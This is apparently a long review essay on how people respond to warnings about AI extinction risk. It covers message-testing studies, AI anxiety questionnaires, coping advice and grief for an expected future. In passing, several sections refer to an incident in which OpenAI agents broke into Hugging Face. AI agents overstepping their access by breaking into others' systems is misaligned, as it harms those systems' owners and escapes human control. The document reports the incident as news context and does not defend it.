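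In 2013, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues applied stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Tannenbaum's team also counted attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour, so both results could be right.

Most of this research is about health, where people can often protect themselves by acting, as a smoker does by quitting. Someone who writes to a legislator about AI gets almost no personal protection from the letter. Tannenbaum's team also found that fear worked better for one-off actions than for repeated ones, and pressing for regulation can take years. The studies give campaigners a good reason to accompany any warning with something people can do, but they are a less reliable guide to how people respond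 to a threat that no individual can avoid.

### The case against leading with extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that the subject of extinction is itself the problem. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, they think governments will act only under public pressure, and they observe that three years of prominent warnings have produced little of it. They offer three psychological reasons:

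1. Reminders of death make people anxious, and people defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message.
2. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feels unrealistic to them.
3. People engage with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people already recognise. The resulting pressure could lead to laws, such as compulsory testing before release, that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological effects occur with AI. The argument therefore depends on how well research in other areas supports each effect, and on whether the effect applies to AI.

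The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and half about something neutral, such as watching television. After a delay, they all judge two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic essay more strongly.

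Brian Burke and colleagues pooled 277 such experiments in 2010 and found a fairly large average effect, a correlation of 0.35. However, published experiments overstate an effect if researchers don't publish their failures. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 21 laboratories repeated one of the best-known studies with about 2,200 participants and found no effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that many of the laboratories had tested fewer people than planned, and that the effect reappears in a narrower analysis. The dispute continues, but the effect is less well established than Trippenbach and colleagues imply by writing of a "universal human tendency".

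Even if reminders of death reliably made people cling to their values, that would be weak evidence that warnings of extinction turn people away. Preferring a patriotic essay is different from refusing to hear about a danger, and the values people cling to may well include protecting children or holding companies to account.

Their research also includes deaths that did not put people off. Participants in their focus groups kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, who had become involved with chatbots, and messages about children did well in their test. In a footnote, they accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced opinion and policy. They attribute this to the fact that Hiroshima and the bombing of European cities were still part of people's experience. That may be right, but it means a subject full of death can mobilise people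 if they can picture it.

There is better evidence that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months. After five years it is 1,024 times its starting size, but someone who extends the first half-year's increase in a straight line expects it to be only 11 times as large. Experiments since the 1970s have found that people underestimate this kind of growth, even educated people who know about the bias. This bias could help explain why the public tends to expect slower progress in AI than experts do.

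The tendency to underestimate exponential growth does not explain why so many people believe the warning and do nothing about it. In YouGov's October 2025 survey, 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and few of them can have reached that view by extrapolating a growth curve. The bias should also make forecasts of mass unemployment less persuasive, since they depend on the same rapid progress, yet jobs were the strongest theme in the message test.

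To support the claim about personal reference, Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that people remember a word better if they have had to decide whether it describes them. Remembering a word is very different from joining a campaign, but Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) offers more relevant support. Teneo, a consultancy, tested arguments in favour of AI on 2,004 British adults in a randomised design. A fairly modest promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service did better than more dramatic visions of how AI might transform society. Those visions did not involve death, so a general preference for the concrete could explain why extinction messages are weak, even if fear of death plays no part.

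If warnings of extinction fail because they are too abstract, real events can make them more concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The account that worked with all four groups began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then turned to catastrophe. The sessions were not a randomised trial, so they can't show how much each stage contributed, or whether the last one added anything.

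A post on the forum LessWrong, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, attributes to Trippenbach and colleagues a third reason that is not one of their three. It argues that a story in which everyone dies has no survivor to root for and no role for the listener to play. This reason fits Witte's model better than any of their three, because it concerns efficacy.

### The test of 18 messages

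On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in an online survey which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by writing to a representative or adding their name to a petition. The researchers had written 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling, a technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

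Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages, and so saw 60 messages, counting repeats. Because the pool had 18 messages, each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each theme 10 times. Across the whole sample, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last.

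The abstract overstates the results when it calls existential risk the lowest theme "across all demographics". The theme ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With so many comparisons, the overall order is unlikely to depend on who happened to answer. The small number of messages is a bigger problem, since only three sentences represent each theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the mental-health average. Without it, the theme scored about zero because people chose the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Three different sentences about extinction might also have scored better or worse.

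MaxDiff measures which messages people say they find more compelling than others, so it is weak evidence of whether a message would move them to act. Respondents have to name a least compelling message in every question, and if they usually name one about extinction, that theme ranks last. Someone whom any of the 18 messages would persuade to write to their senator could therefore give the same answers as someone whom none would persuade. The scores also don't measure whether reading about extinction made people less willing to act than reading nothing, which is the evidence needed to claim that such messages turn people away.

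Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. The focus groups give some reason to doubt those predictions for the winning theme, because people who cared deeply about jobs rarely saw a connection between politics and the threat to their own work, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. The other two work for Blue State, a campaigning and communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All three organisations have a stake in the idea that well-designed campaigns can change policy. But the authors say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

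### A British trial in which anger predicted action

The UK research group Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI in a randomised trial of 3,467 people. One of its staff summarised the results in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*. Arguments about AI's environmental effects made people most willing to act. Arguments about job losses were much less effective, and those about extinction were the least effective.

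*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered study of British adults. On an index of willingness to act, extinction scored 14, compared with 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses and 38 for harm to relationships. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The index is a relative scale with its top argument set at 100, so a modest difference in willingness can look large. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act on a warning of extinction. Signing the petition is closer to real behaviour than stating a preference, but the figure of a quarter covers all participants together, so it doesn't show which argument led people to sign.

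The American and British researchers both found extinction the weakest of the harms they tested, and the result is more credible because they used different methods in different countries. Their findings on jobs differ. Americans put jobs first among six themes that did not include the environment, while in Britain job losses came well behind environmental harm. Losing a job is a very concrete and personal harm, so concreteness alone cannot explain what mobilises people.

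Anger may be part of it. In the British trial, anger was the emotion most strongly associated with willingness to act, ahead of fear and anxiety. People are usually angry at someone, and a proposed data centre has an owner to blame and officials who can refuse its planning application. However, the trial randomised the arguments, not people's emotions. People already inclined to campaign may get angry more easily, and if so, making others angry would achieve less than the association suggests.

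A warning of extinction can also name culprits if it focuses on particular companies and what they chose to release. Another trial could test whether that would close the gap.

Social Change Lab has its own interests. It promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and funders could use immediately in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its Manifund appeal for money to run message experiments. Its recent donors included the Climate Emergency Fund, and in its Truthout summary it urged climate organisers and funders to note the findings. Registering the plans in advance limits how far these interests could influence the analysis, but someone else still needs to repeat the trial.

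A third study bears on efficacy, although it did not concern extinction. The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, included 8,255 people in its research on AI's social implications (*Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026). In *Framing the Social Implications of AI*, it recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI to serve the public. If a harm is inevitable, no response to it can work, so Witte's model would predict that people who accept that claim will manage their fear rather than respond to the danger.

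### An hour of argument at Harvard

A MaxDiff test describes extinction in a sentence or two. Nate Soares had much longer at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, when he presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

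Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The rise in the median from 50 to 70 per cent makes the change in people's estimates look bigger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60 and 60–80. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so it can jump by 20 points when only a few people near the middle move to the next range. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

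| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers changed their answers the most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but only two of the ten experts changed their answers. The other eight may already have heard the arguments.

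The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before the talk, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. About 180 people attended. Of these, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 people. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

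The study also had no comparison group. People who had just listened to a speaker for an hour may have given the answer he hoped for, though anonymity would have reduced the pressure. The speaker, Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study and is president of the campaigning group MIRI.

Despite those reservations, the result counts against the idea that most people cannot take in an argument about their own extinction. Only 7 per cent lowered their estimate, and the audience's average confidence in its answers rose. But the survey did not measure whether anyone was frightened or did anything afterwards. An argument that persuades people who hear it in full can still work poorly as a one-line message to people preoccupied with everyday concerns such as rent.

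In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson describes a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes reading an explainer on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Asking people whether an article has changed their minds tends to exaggerate its effect, because they can guess the purpose of the question. It would be better to randomly assign people to read either the explainer or something else, and then compare the two groups' views.

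### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics complain that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, and a similarly dismissive *Washington Post* article.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from the immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total, the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits.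 A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up by a point. The change is small, but people read only five headlines. If reminders of death made most people reject the message, the ratings should have stayed the same or fallen.

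Reading about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk also slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. In the second, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which points towards distraction.

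Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects among that many, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance. In the third, larger experiment, the estimate was slightly positive instead.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least in the minutes afterwards.

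The critics also worry about newspapers, funders and legislators, who have limited space, money and time. A person can rate two dangers highly, but a committee that devotes its only hearing to superintelligence has none left for deepfakes. The experiments used rating scales, which can't measure this kind of crowding out, so they don't settle whether it happens.

### Sharing a warning and working on the problem

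A large study of climate messages gives a reason to consider how widely a warning spreads separately from how much effort it inspires. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One intervention presented frightening facts about the effects of climate change. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information on social media, and effort on a dull number-checking task that paid for real trees to be planted.

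The frightening facts increased sharing by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention. They also lowered the number of trees that people earned, the measure of effort, though none of the 11 interventions raised that number overall. Belief rose most, but only by about 2 per cent, when an intervention made climate change feel closer to people's own lives. This gives some support to what Trippenbach and colleagues say about personal reference.

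Tree planting is an imperfect stand-in for political action. People may have lost heart, as Witte's model would suggest, or just been tired of the study by the time they reached the numbers. And someone who only shares a warning may pass it to a friend who goes on to organise a protest, which a study of separate individuals would miss. Still, how widely a gloomy message spreads is not a good measure of what people will do about it.

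Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, gave his warning in September 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, got 681 new volunteers that week, up from about 100 a week since the Hugging Face incident.

That is nearly a sevenfold rise, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that talk of extinction cannot mobilise anyone. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, so the warning may not have caused the whole rise. Even if it did, 681 volunteers is about five for every million views of Coxon's post.

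Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, grew increasingly alarmed over the summer, first by the Hugging Face incident and then by Coxon's warning. She joined Pull The Plug, a group of about 300 members that favours direct action, and filmed two others unfurling a banner at a technology industry dinner. She said it was easy to spiral into thinking that it was too late, and she wanted to show people that they "don't have to feel powerless". Her fear led to action once she had found something she could do with other people. Reports about protesters leave out people who heard the same news and switched it off, so her case doesn't show how common her response is.

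## Anxiety about AI and how people live with it

Many people who are alarmed about AI lie awake, check the news too often or mention their worry to their doctor, but never go to a protest. Psychologists have written questionnaires to measure this unease, but an average score on the best-known one can come entirely from worry about learning new software. Research on treatment has barely begun, so most advice on coping draws on research into other fears.

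### Work, worth, relationships and survival

*Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review for psychiatrists, treats AI anxiety as a stress response. This anxiety can worsen existing problems, such as depression or obsessive checking, but there is little evidence that it causes a mental disorder by itself.

A translator who expects to lose clients to a chatbot is anxious about work. She may also fear that a skill she spent twenty years learning no longer matters much, which is an anxiety about worth that another job would not necessarily cure. A father whose son confides in a chatbot instead of friends is anxious about relationships. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone she loves is anxious about survival, and may hardly be worried about her own job.

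Jo divides the subject slightly differently, into five kinds of anxiety: about keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, being at the mercy of systems nobody can explain, the blurring line between people and machines, and catastrophe. One kind can lead to another, as when a person who can't keep up with new tools starts to expect redundancy. But they call for different help, since a training course might reassure the translator but would do nothing for the woman who fears extinction.

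### What a high score means

Wang and Wang's Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale has 21 statements. People rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so totals run from 21 to 147. For *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (2025), Hajek, Zwar and colleagues gave a German version to 3,270 adults aged 18 to 74 in January 2025.

| Subject | Number of statements |
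|---|---|
| Learning to use AI, or keeping up with it | 8 |
| Becoming dependent on AI, or lazier because of it | 3 |
| AI or robots replacing people or their jobs | 3 |
| Finding human-like AI or robots frightening | 3 |
| AI getting out of control, or robots becoming independent | 2 |
| Misuse of AI | 1 |
| Unspecified problems with AI | 1 |

None of the statements mentions extinction. One is about being afraid to read the instructions for an AI product. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives the English wording of another as "Learning to use AI techniques/products makes me anxious".

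A man who strongly agrees with all eight statements about learning and strongly disagrees with the other 13 scores 8 × 7 + 13 × 1 = 69, just below the German average of 69.6. A woman who strongly agrees with the two statements about control and strongly disagrees with everything else scores 2 × 7 + 19 × 1 = 33. Her score would count as unusually low anxiety, even though she may expect AI to take over the world.

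In Germany, retired people had some of the highest average anxiety scores, although they have no job to lose. Scores were also high among older people and those with less education, which would make sense if much of the anxiety came from unfamiliarity with the technology.

People with higher scores also reported more symptoms of depression and general anxiety. The correlation with general anxiety was 0.34, so the two measures share about 12 per cent of their variation. Worry about AI may have made some people more anxious, but people who worry about everything will also worry about AI. Surveying people only once can't show which explanation is right.

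### A Saudi study and a Turkish one

For *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 people in Saudi Arabia through social media between July and December 2023, excluding anyone with a diagnosed mental disorder. They took an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements about death, fate, guilt, condemnation, emptiness and meaninglessness, and added a phrase about recent AI development to the start of each. They reported that 96 per cent of participants feared death and 92.7 per cent feared meaninglessness, and warned of a "psychological pandemic".

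The results don't support that warning. Nearly half the participants, 143 people, had not heard of recent AI such as ChatGPT. Their average score was 8.62 out of 13, almost the same as the 8.65 of those who had tried it. If AI were causing the anxiety, people who had not heard of it should have had less. Many participants probably ignored the added phrase and answered about life in general. The researchers could have checked this by giving some people the original questionnaire.

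The headline figure of 96 per cent is also a generous count. Only 90.3 per cent agreed that they often think anxiously about death, so the higher figure seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to either of the two statements about death. The paper also gives three different numbers of participants with jobs: 97, 175 and 193.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025), a larger study in Türkiye, surveyed 1,151 adults online and on paper between July and October 2024. The survey had 63 statements in nine groups, one of which was about AI rebelling against human control. On a scale from 1 to 5, that fear averaged 3.03, compared with 3.70 for general unease about AI and 2.88 for fear of job losses. Answers about rebellion varied the most, so the average near the midpoint hides much disagreement.

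People who used AI were slightly more uneasy about it than people who did not (3.82 against 3.60). American polls, which asked different questions, have found users less pessimistic than non-users. Age made no detectable difference in the Turkish sample, and the differences between men and women were small.

General unease was strongest among people who thought society overlooks AI's consequences. Uğur and Dursun recommend teaching people more about AI, partly because willingness to learn about it was associated with less anxiety after they adjusted for people's other answers. Before the adjustment, people who were more willing to learn were considerably more anxious, with a correlation of 0.61.

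Another reason to be careful with the adjusted results is that two of the reported figures don't match. Uğur and Dursun report that their model explains 51.2 per cent of the variation in general unease. With ten predictors and 1,151 people, that implies an F statistic (a test of the whole model) of about 120, but they report 46. The model also leaves out the fear of rebellion, so it can't show how much that fear contributes to unease.

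The German, Saudi and Turkish researchers each questioned people only once. To find out whether worry about AI makes people ill, researchers would have to measure both the worry and the symptoms in the same people several times. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* comes closest among recent studies. Its researchers asked students about their dependence on AI in January 2026, their avoidance of unpleasant feelings in March and their anxiety symptoms in June. But dependence on AI is different from fear of it, and because the researchers didn't measure anxiety in January, the study can't show that anyone's anxiety grew.

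### What patients and people in AI safety describe

In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026), a general practitioner at the University of Melbourne, describes a patient who told him this, half-smiling but unsettled. He saw no panic attack or clinical disorder. The patient felt that the world was changing very fast and that nobody had asked people like them about it. Blashki lists worries about jobs, privacy, fake videos, education and the power of a few companies. He considers fears of an AI apocalypse uncommon in everyday life, though they surface when the news reports AI behaving strangely. He wrote this in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident, so doctors may be hearing more of those fears now.

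Mary Alvord, a psychologist near Washington, had earlier described a similar mix of concerns in Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*. Her clients of all ages brought up privacy, job losses, students cheating and the possibility that humans would become obsolete.

Some people who follow AI safety closely describe more intense anxiety. One wrote online of nightmares and constant rumination after starting to feel, physically, that AI might kill them within five years. Since an earlier scare, they had stayed calm by relying on reasons why the current kind of AI would never become superintelligent. Within a few weeks those reasons had stopped comforting them, and they expected to feel worse as systems improved. It is hard for someone to assess an argument fairly when they also rely on it to stay calm, because giving up the argument means losing that calm.

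Others answered with their own experiences. One said the belief that humanity would probably not survive had felt raw for about 18 months, then came to feel like an ordinary fact about the world. Another was stuck on whether to retrain as a nurse, which might make sense if AI takes over office work but would be a poor use of the time left if AI kills everyone.

These accounts give an idea of what severe AI anxiety is like, but not of how common it is, because they come from people who had asked for help with anxiety or wanted to offer it. People who read the same arguments without becoming anxious had less reason to write.

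### Advice on coping, and how much of it has evidence

A sensible first step is to work out what the worry is about. Blashki finds that anxiety usually eases once a concern is specific enough to act on, and "AI" is too broad for that. In *For every ailment under the sun*, Duleba suggests then separating what one can control from what one can't. Duleba, who was a therapist before she joined MIRI, thinks that for most people extinction risk is mainly outside their control. She recommends working on what one can control and accepting the rest, which includes taking time to grieve.

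Nobody seems to have tested this sorting exercise for AI anxiety, but there is evidence for acceptance in a comparable situation. In 2017 Phyllis Butow and colleagues published a trial with 222 cancer survivors who feared that the disease would return. A therapy that included acceptance and practice in directing attention reduced their fear more than relaxation training did. The therapists did not tell patients that their cancer would stay away, since no therapist could promise that.

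News is easier to control. Jo advises choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, and not searching for AI news before bed or when already anxious. People often search for reassurance and find something worse. In a small British experiment in 1997, people who watched 14 minutes of negative television news became sadder and more anxious, and then worried more about personal problems unrelated to the news. This supports the general advice to limit news, but it doesn't show how much AI news is too much or whether cutting down brings lasting relief.

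Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients examine their anxious thoughts and test them against the evidence, has much stronger support. Joseph Carpenter and colleagues pooled 41 placebo-controlled trials in 2018 and found a moderate benefit for anxiety and related disorders, though none of the trials was about AI. Jo suggests helping a patient move from "AI will completely replace my job" to the thought that AI may automate some tasks while her judgement still matters, which is useful if it is true of her job.

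Jo also recommends gradual exposure, starting with something easy such as having an AI system summarise a document. A person who is afraid of looking stupid can find out in ten minutes that she can manage. This exercise can't reassure someone who fears extinction, because a good summary doesn't show what a far more capable system would do. Acceptance and commitment therapy may suit that fear better. A patient learns to notice "I am having the thought that AI will kill us" and carry on with what matters to her, without first having to decide whether the thought is true.

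Duleba recommends that people keep up ordinary commitments and go on improving their own lives and their corner of the world, because they will be glad they did whether or not catastrophe comes. She also recommends enjoying some of the rewards now instead of saving them all for retirement. This advice resembles behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients plan worthwhile activities rather than wait to feel better. Randomised trials support it for depression, but researchers have not tested it on dread about AI.

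Research on climate anxiety gives some support to the usual advice to seek company and take action. In a 2022 study of 284 American students, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues found that climate anxiety was less closely linked to depression among those who took part in collective action. They found no such difference for individual action, such as recycling. Acting with others may protect people, but depressed students may also have had less energy for joining groups.

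Kat Lyons, an artist who worked on the television series *Futurama*, told Scientific American that being active in a union had been crucial to feeling more secure about AI. A volunteer who campaigns for a pause in AI development tells newcomers that action is the antidote to anxiety, but reports still being anxious when acting and depressed when not. The volunteer's anxiety is now about giving presentations and talking to strangers rather than the end of the world. That may well be an improvement, but people who expect campaigning to bring calm could be disappointed. Duleba does not treat campaigning as a duty and tells people that they may put their effort into something unrelated to AI.

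None of this replaces professional help for someone who has stopped sleeping, can't work, is withdrawing from other people or has suicidal thoughts. Jo also warns that turning to a chatbot for comfort may help for an evening, but that some vulnerable patients start to use it in place of friends or treatment.

### Whether calming people treats a sound response as an illness

If AI could cause a catastrophe, a person who loses sleep over it may understand the situation correctly. In that case, a therapist who calms her down has treated the wrong problem. Doctors see patients who are miserable for obvious reasons, such as a divorce, a lost job and a cancer diagnosis in the same year, and few doctors would call their sadness a mistake.

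Some of the clinical advice is open to this objection. Jo wants patients to see AI as a tool they can understand and manage instead of an uncontrollable threat. Experts disagree about whether AI can be controlled, at least for future systems, so a therapist who teaches this view is taking a side. Jo also asks clinicians to judge whether a fear is out of proportion to the threat, but AI researchers' estimates of the threat differ so widely that clinicians have no agreed figure to compare a patient's fear with.

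A therapist who simply accepts a patient's certainty of doom also takes a side. If the alarm is mistaken, the patient is suffering needlessly, and the best arguments against it may help her more than acceptance would. Someone who has read only one side has good reason to read the other, whichever is right.

A better test is how the worry affects a person's life. Two sisters might both put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. One thinks about it most weeks, but she works, sees her friends and changes her estimate when she reads something convincing. The other checks her phone at three in the morning, has stopped answering messages and can't consider any evidence that things might go well. The second sister needs help even if her estimate is right, and the help can succeed without changing it.

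Distress can also make people worse at dealing with the danger. Alvord thinks some anxiety motivates people and too much paralyses them. In 2016 Tim Moran pooled 177 samples and found that more anxious people did somewhat worse on tests of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The evidence is mostly correlational, and remembering strings of digits is a different task from judging an argument about superintelligence. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that the most frightened people think most clearly.

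Treating severe anxiety may do little harm to a campaign, though campaigners might worry that calmer people will put less pressure on governments. In the British message trial, willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with anxiety.

When AI threatens someone's job, Jo accepts that individual therapy may not be enough and recommends retraining, support from colleagues and clear communication from managers. A breathing exercise might help a translator sleep, but if her employer plans to replace her, she also needs to know when she will be replaced and what other work there is.

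## Grief for a future that may not come

People can grieve for a future they had counted on before they know whether they will lose it. People who have written about feeling this grief over AI mourn the family life they planned, the value of a craft, or the hope that humanity will last. Some people believe that mourning helps us face a danger and act against it, but there is little evidence for this.

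### What grief responds to

Michael Cholbi, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, told Zan Boag of New Philosopher magazine that grief is our response to a change in a relationship in which we have invested our identity. Such a relationship is central to how we think of ourselves and gives us reasons for what we do from day to day. On this account, a man may grieve for a brother he rarely saw but feel only brief sadness about a neighbour he greeted every morning.

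Cholbi sees grief as a long period of attention to a loss rather than a single emotion. It can include anger, guilt and anxiety as well as sadness, and each can help a grieving person see what she values. A widow who is angry with her husband for neglecting his health may learn something about the marriage that she would not have learned from sadness alone. Cholbi therefore thinks grief can bring self-knowledge, though he accepts that some people never recover from it.

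People can grieve even when nobody has died. Cholbi mentions divorce, retirement, and parents who feel a loss when a child outgrows an age they had become used to. He also says that we grieve most for a relationship "as it was or as we assumed it to be". When such an assumption is about the future, it can fail long before that future arrives.

### Whether a person can grieve for what may not happen

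In 1944 the psychiatrist Erich Lindemann coined the term "anticipatory grief" for mourning that begins before a loss. He described a soldier who came home from the front to a wife who no longer loved him and wanted a divorce. Lindemann thought she had feared her husband's death so much that she had already mourned him and let him go. If he was right, people can grieve for a death that never happens, and that grief can itself do harm.

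Grieving early doesn't seem to spare people grief later. Cholbi observed that most of us expect to outlive our parents and still grieve when they die. In 2016 Mette Nielsen and colleagues reviewed studies of people caring for a dying relative and found that those with the most severe grief before the death tended to have more trouble afterwards.

Anxiety may also be a more common response to an expected loss than grief, as Comtesse, Ertl and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change*. They reserve "grief" for losses that have already happened and for future occasions that bring those losses to mind. A skier whose mountain has lost its snow, for example, may grieve that she will never teach her children to ski there. This is a proposal about how to use the terms, and they did not test it on anyone.

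By that standard, grief over AI needs a loss in the present. Young's essay *Grief is a fire sale* (2024) is not about AI, but it suggests what that loss could be. He describes grief as disorientation between the future a person used to expect and the one they expect now. In one of his examples, a ten-year friendship ended, and he lost the decades of jokes and company he had looked forward to.

A smaller example is Young's play-money bet that Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, would plead guilty to fraud. Young first put the probability at perhaps 60 to 70 per cent, then lowered it to 20 per cent or less after more research. The value to him of a share that paid 100 points on a guilty plea therefore fell from about 65 points to 20 or less, although nothing had changed in court.

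The market price was still about 50, so he could sell to someone more confident of a plea. A woman who has built her life around a future that now looks unlikely can't sell that future to someone more confident of it. Her loss of confidence is real when it happens, even if her old expectation later turns out to be right.

### An expected life, a craft and humanity's future

Jurkovic (2025) opens *Mourning a life without AI* with his only pair of winter boots, which he thinks he will probably never replace. A member of the AI safety community, he had hoped to raise a family in a world like today's and now expects that he won't. He puts his p(doom) at about two-thirds and thinks AI will more likely than not kill everyone within 20 years.

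Much of his grief would remain if he learned that everyone would survive, because he expects superintelligence to transform ordinary life even if it goes well. He thinks AI improves his life in expectation (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) because it might let people live for billions of years in a utopia. He compares this to a button with a 60 per cent chance of killing him and a 15 per cent chance of sending him to that utopia. Pressing it would have an extremely high expected value, but he would still be very scared to do it.

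Jurkovic also thinks that technology could one day simulate the family life he wanted, but he wants the real one. On Cholbi's account, this preference makes sense because people invest their identity in a particular life, and a life that is better on average does not replace it.

Readers who commented on Jurkovic's essay disputed both his forecast and his conclusion. One gave him a better than 90 per cent chance of raising a child to adulthood if he tried, and put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at roughly 1 per cent. She added that, historically, about half of all children died before they were 15, and people had families anyway. Another commenter, the parent of a two-year-old, said they would still have loved those two years if the world ended tomorrow. If Jurkovic decides not to have children and his forecast is wrong, he will have lost the family he mourns through his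 own decision.

People can grieve the loss of a craft without expecting superintelligence. In *Grief in the AI Age*, Frost describes designers and developers who ask what their careers were for if a machine can produce a website in seconds. Psychologists have found yearning, a central feature of grief, in people who have lost their jobs, so Frost's use of the word "grief" is not merely figurative.

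Someone can also keep their job but lose part of what made it worth doing. A furniture designer may still earn well but be sad that customers can't tell his drawings from a machine's. Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* considers what meaning life would still have if AI spared humanity but did everything better than people do.

Grief for humanity's future is often grief for a particular person. A mother in a community concerned about AI risk wrote online that she considers the loss of value over trillions of years the worst thing about extinction. Her feelings, though, are mostly about her son, who might not grow up. When a friend pointed out that AI could raise her son's life expectancy, she found this surprisingly reassuring. Jurkovic made almost the same calculation about himself but continued to grieve.

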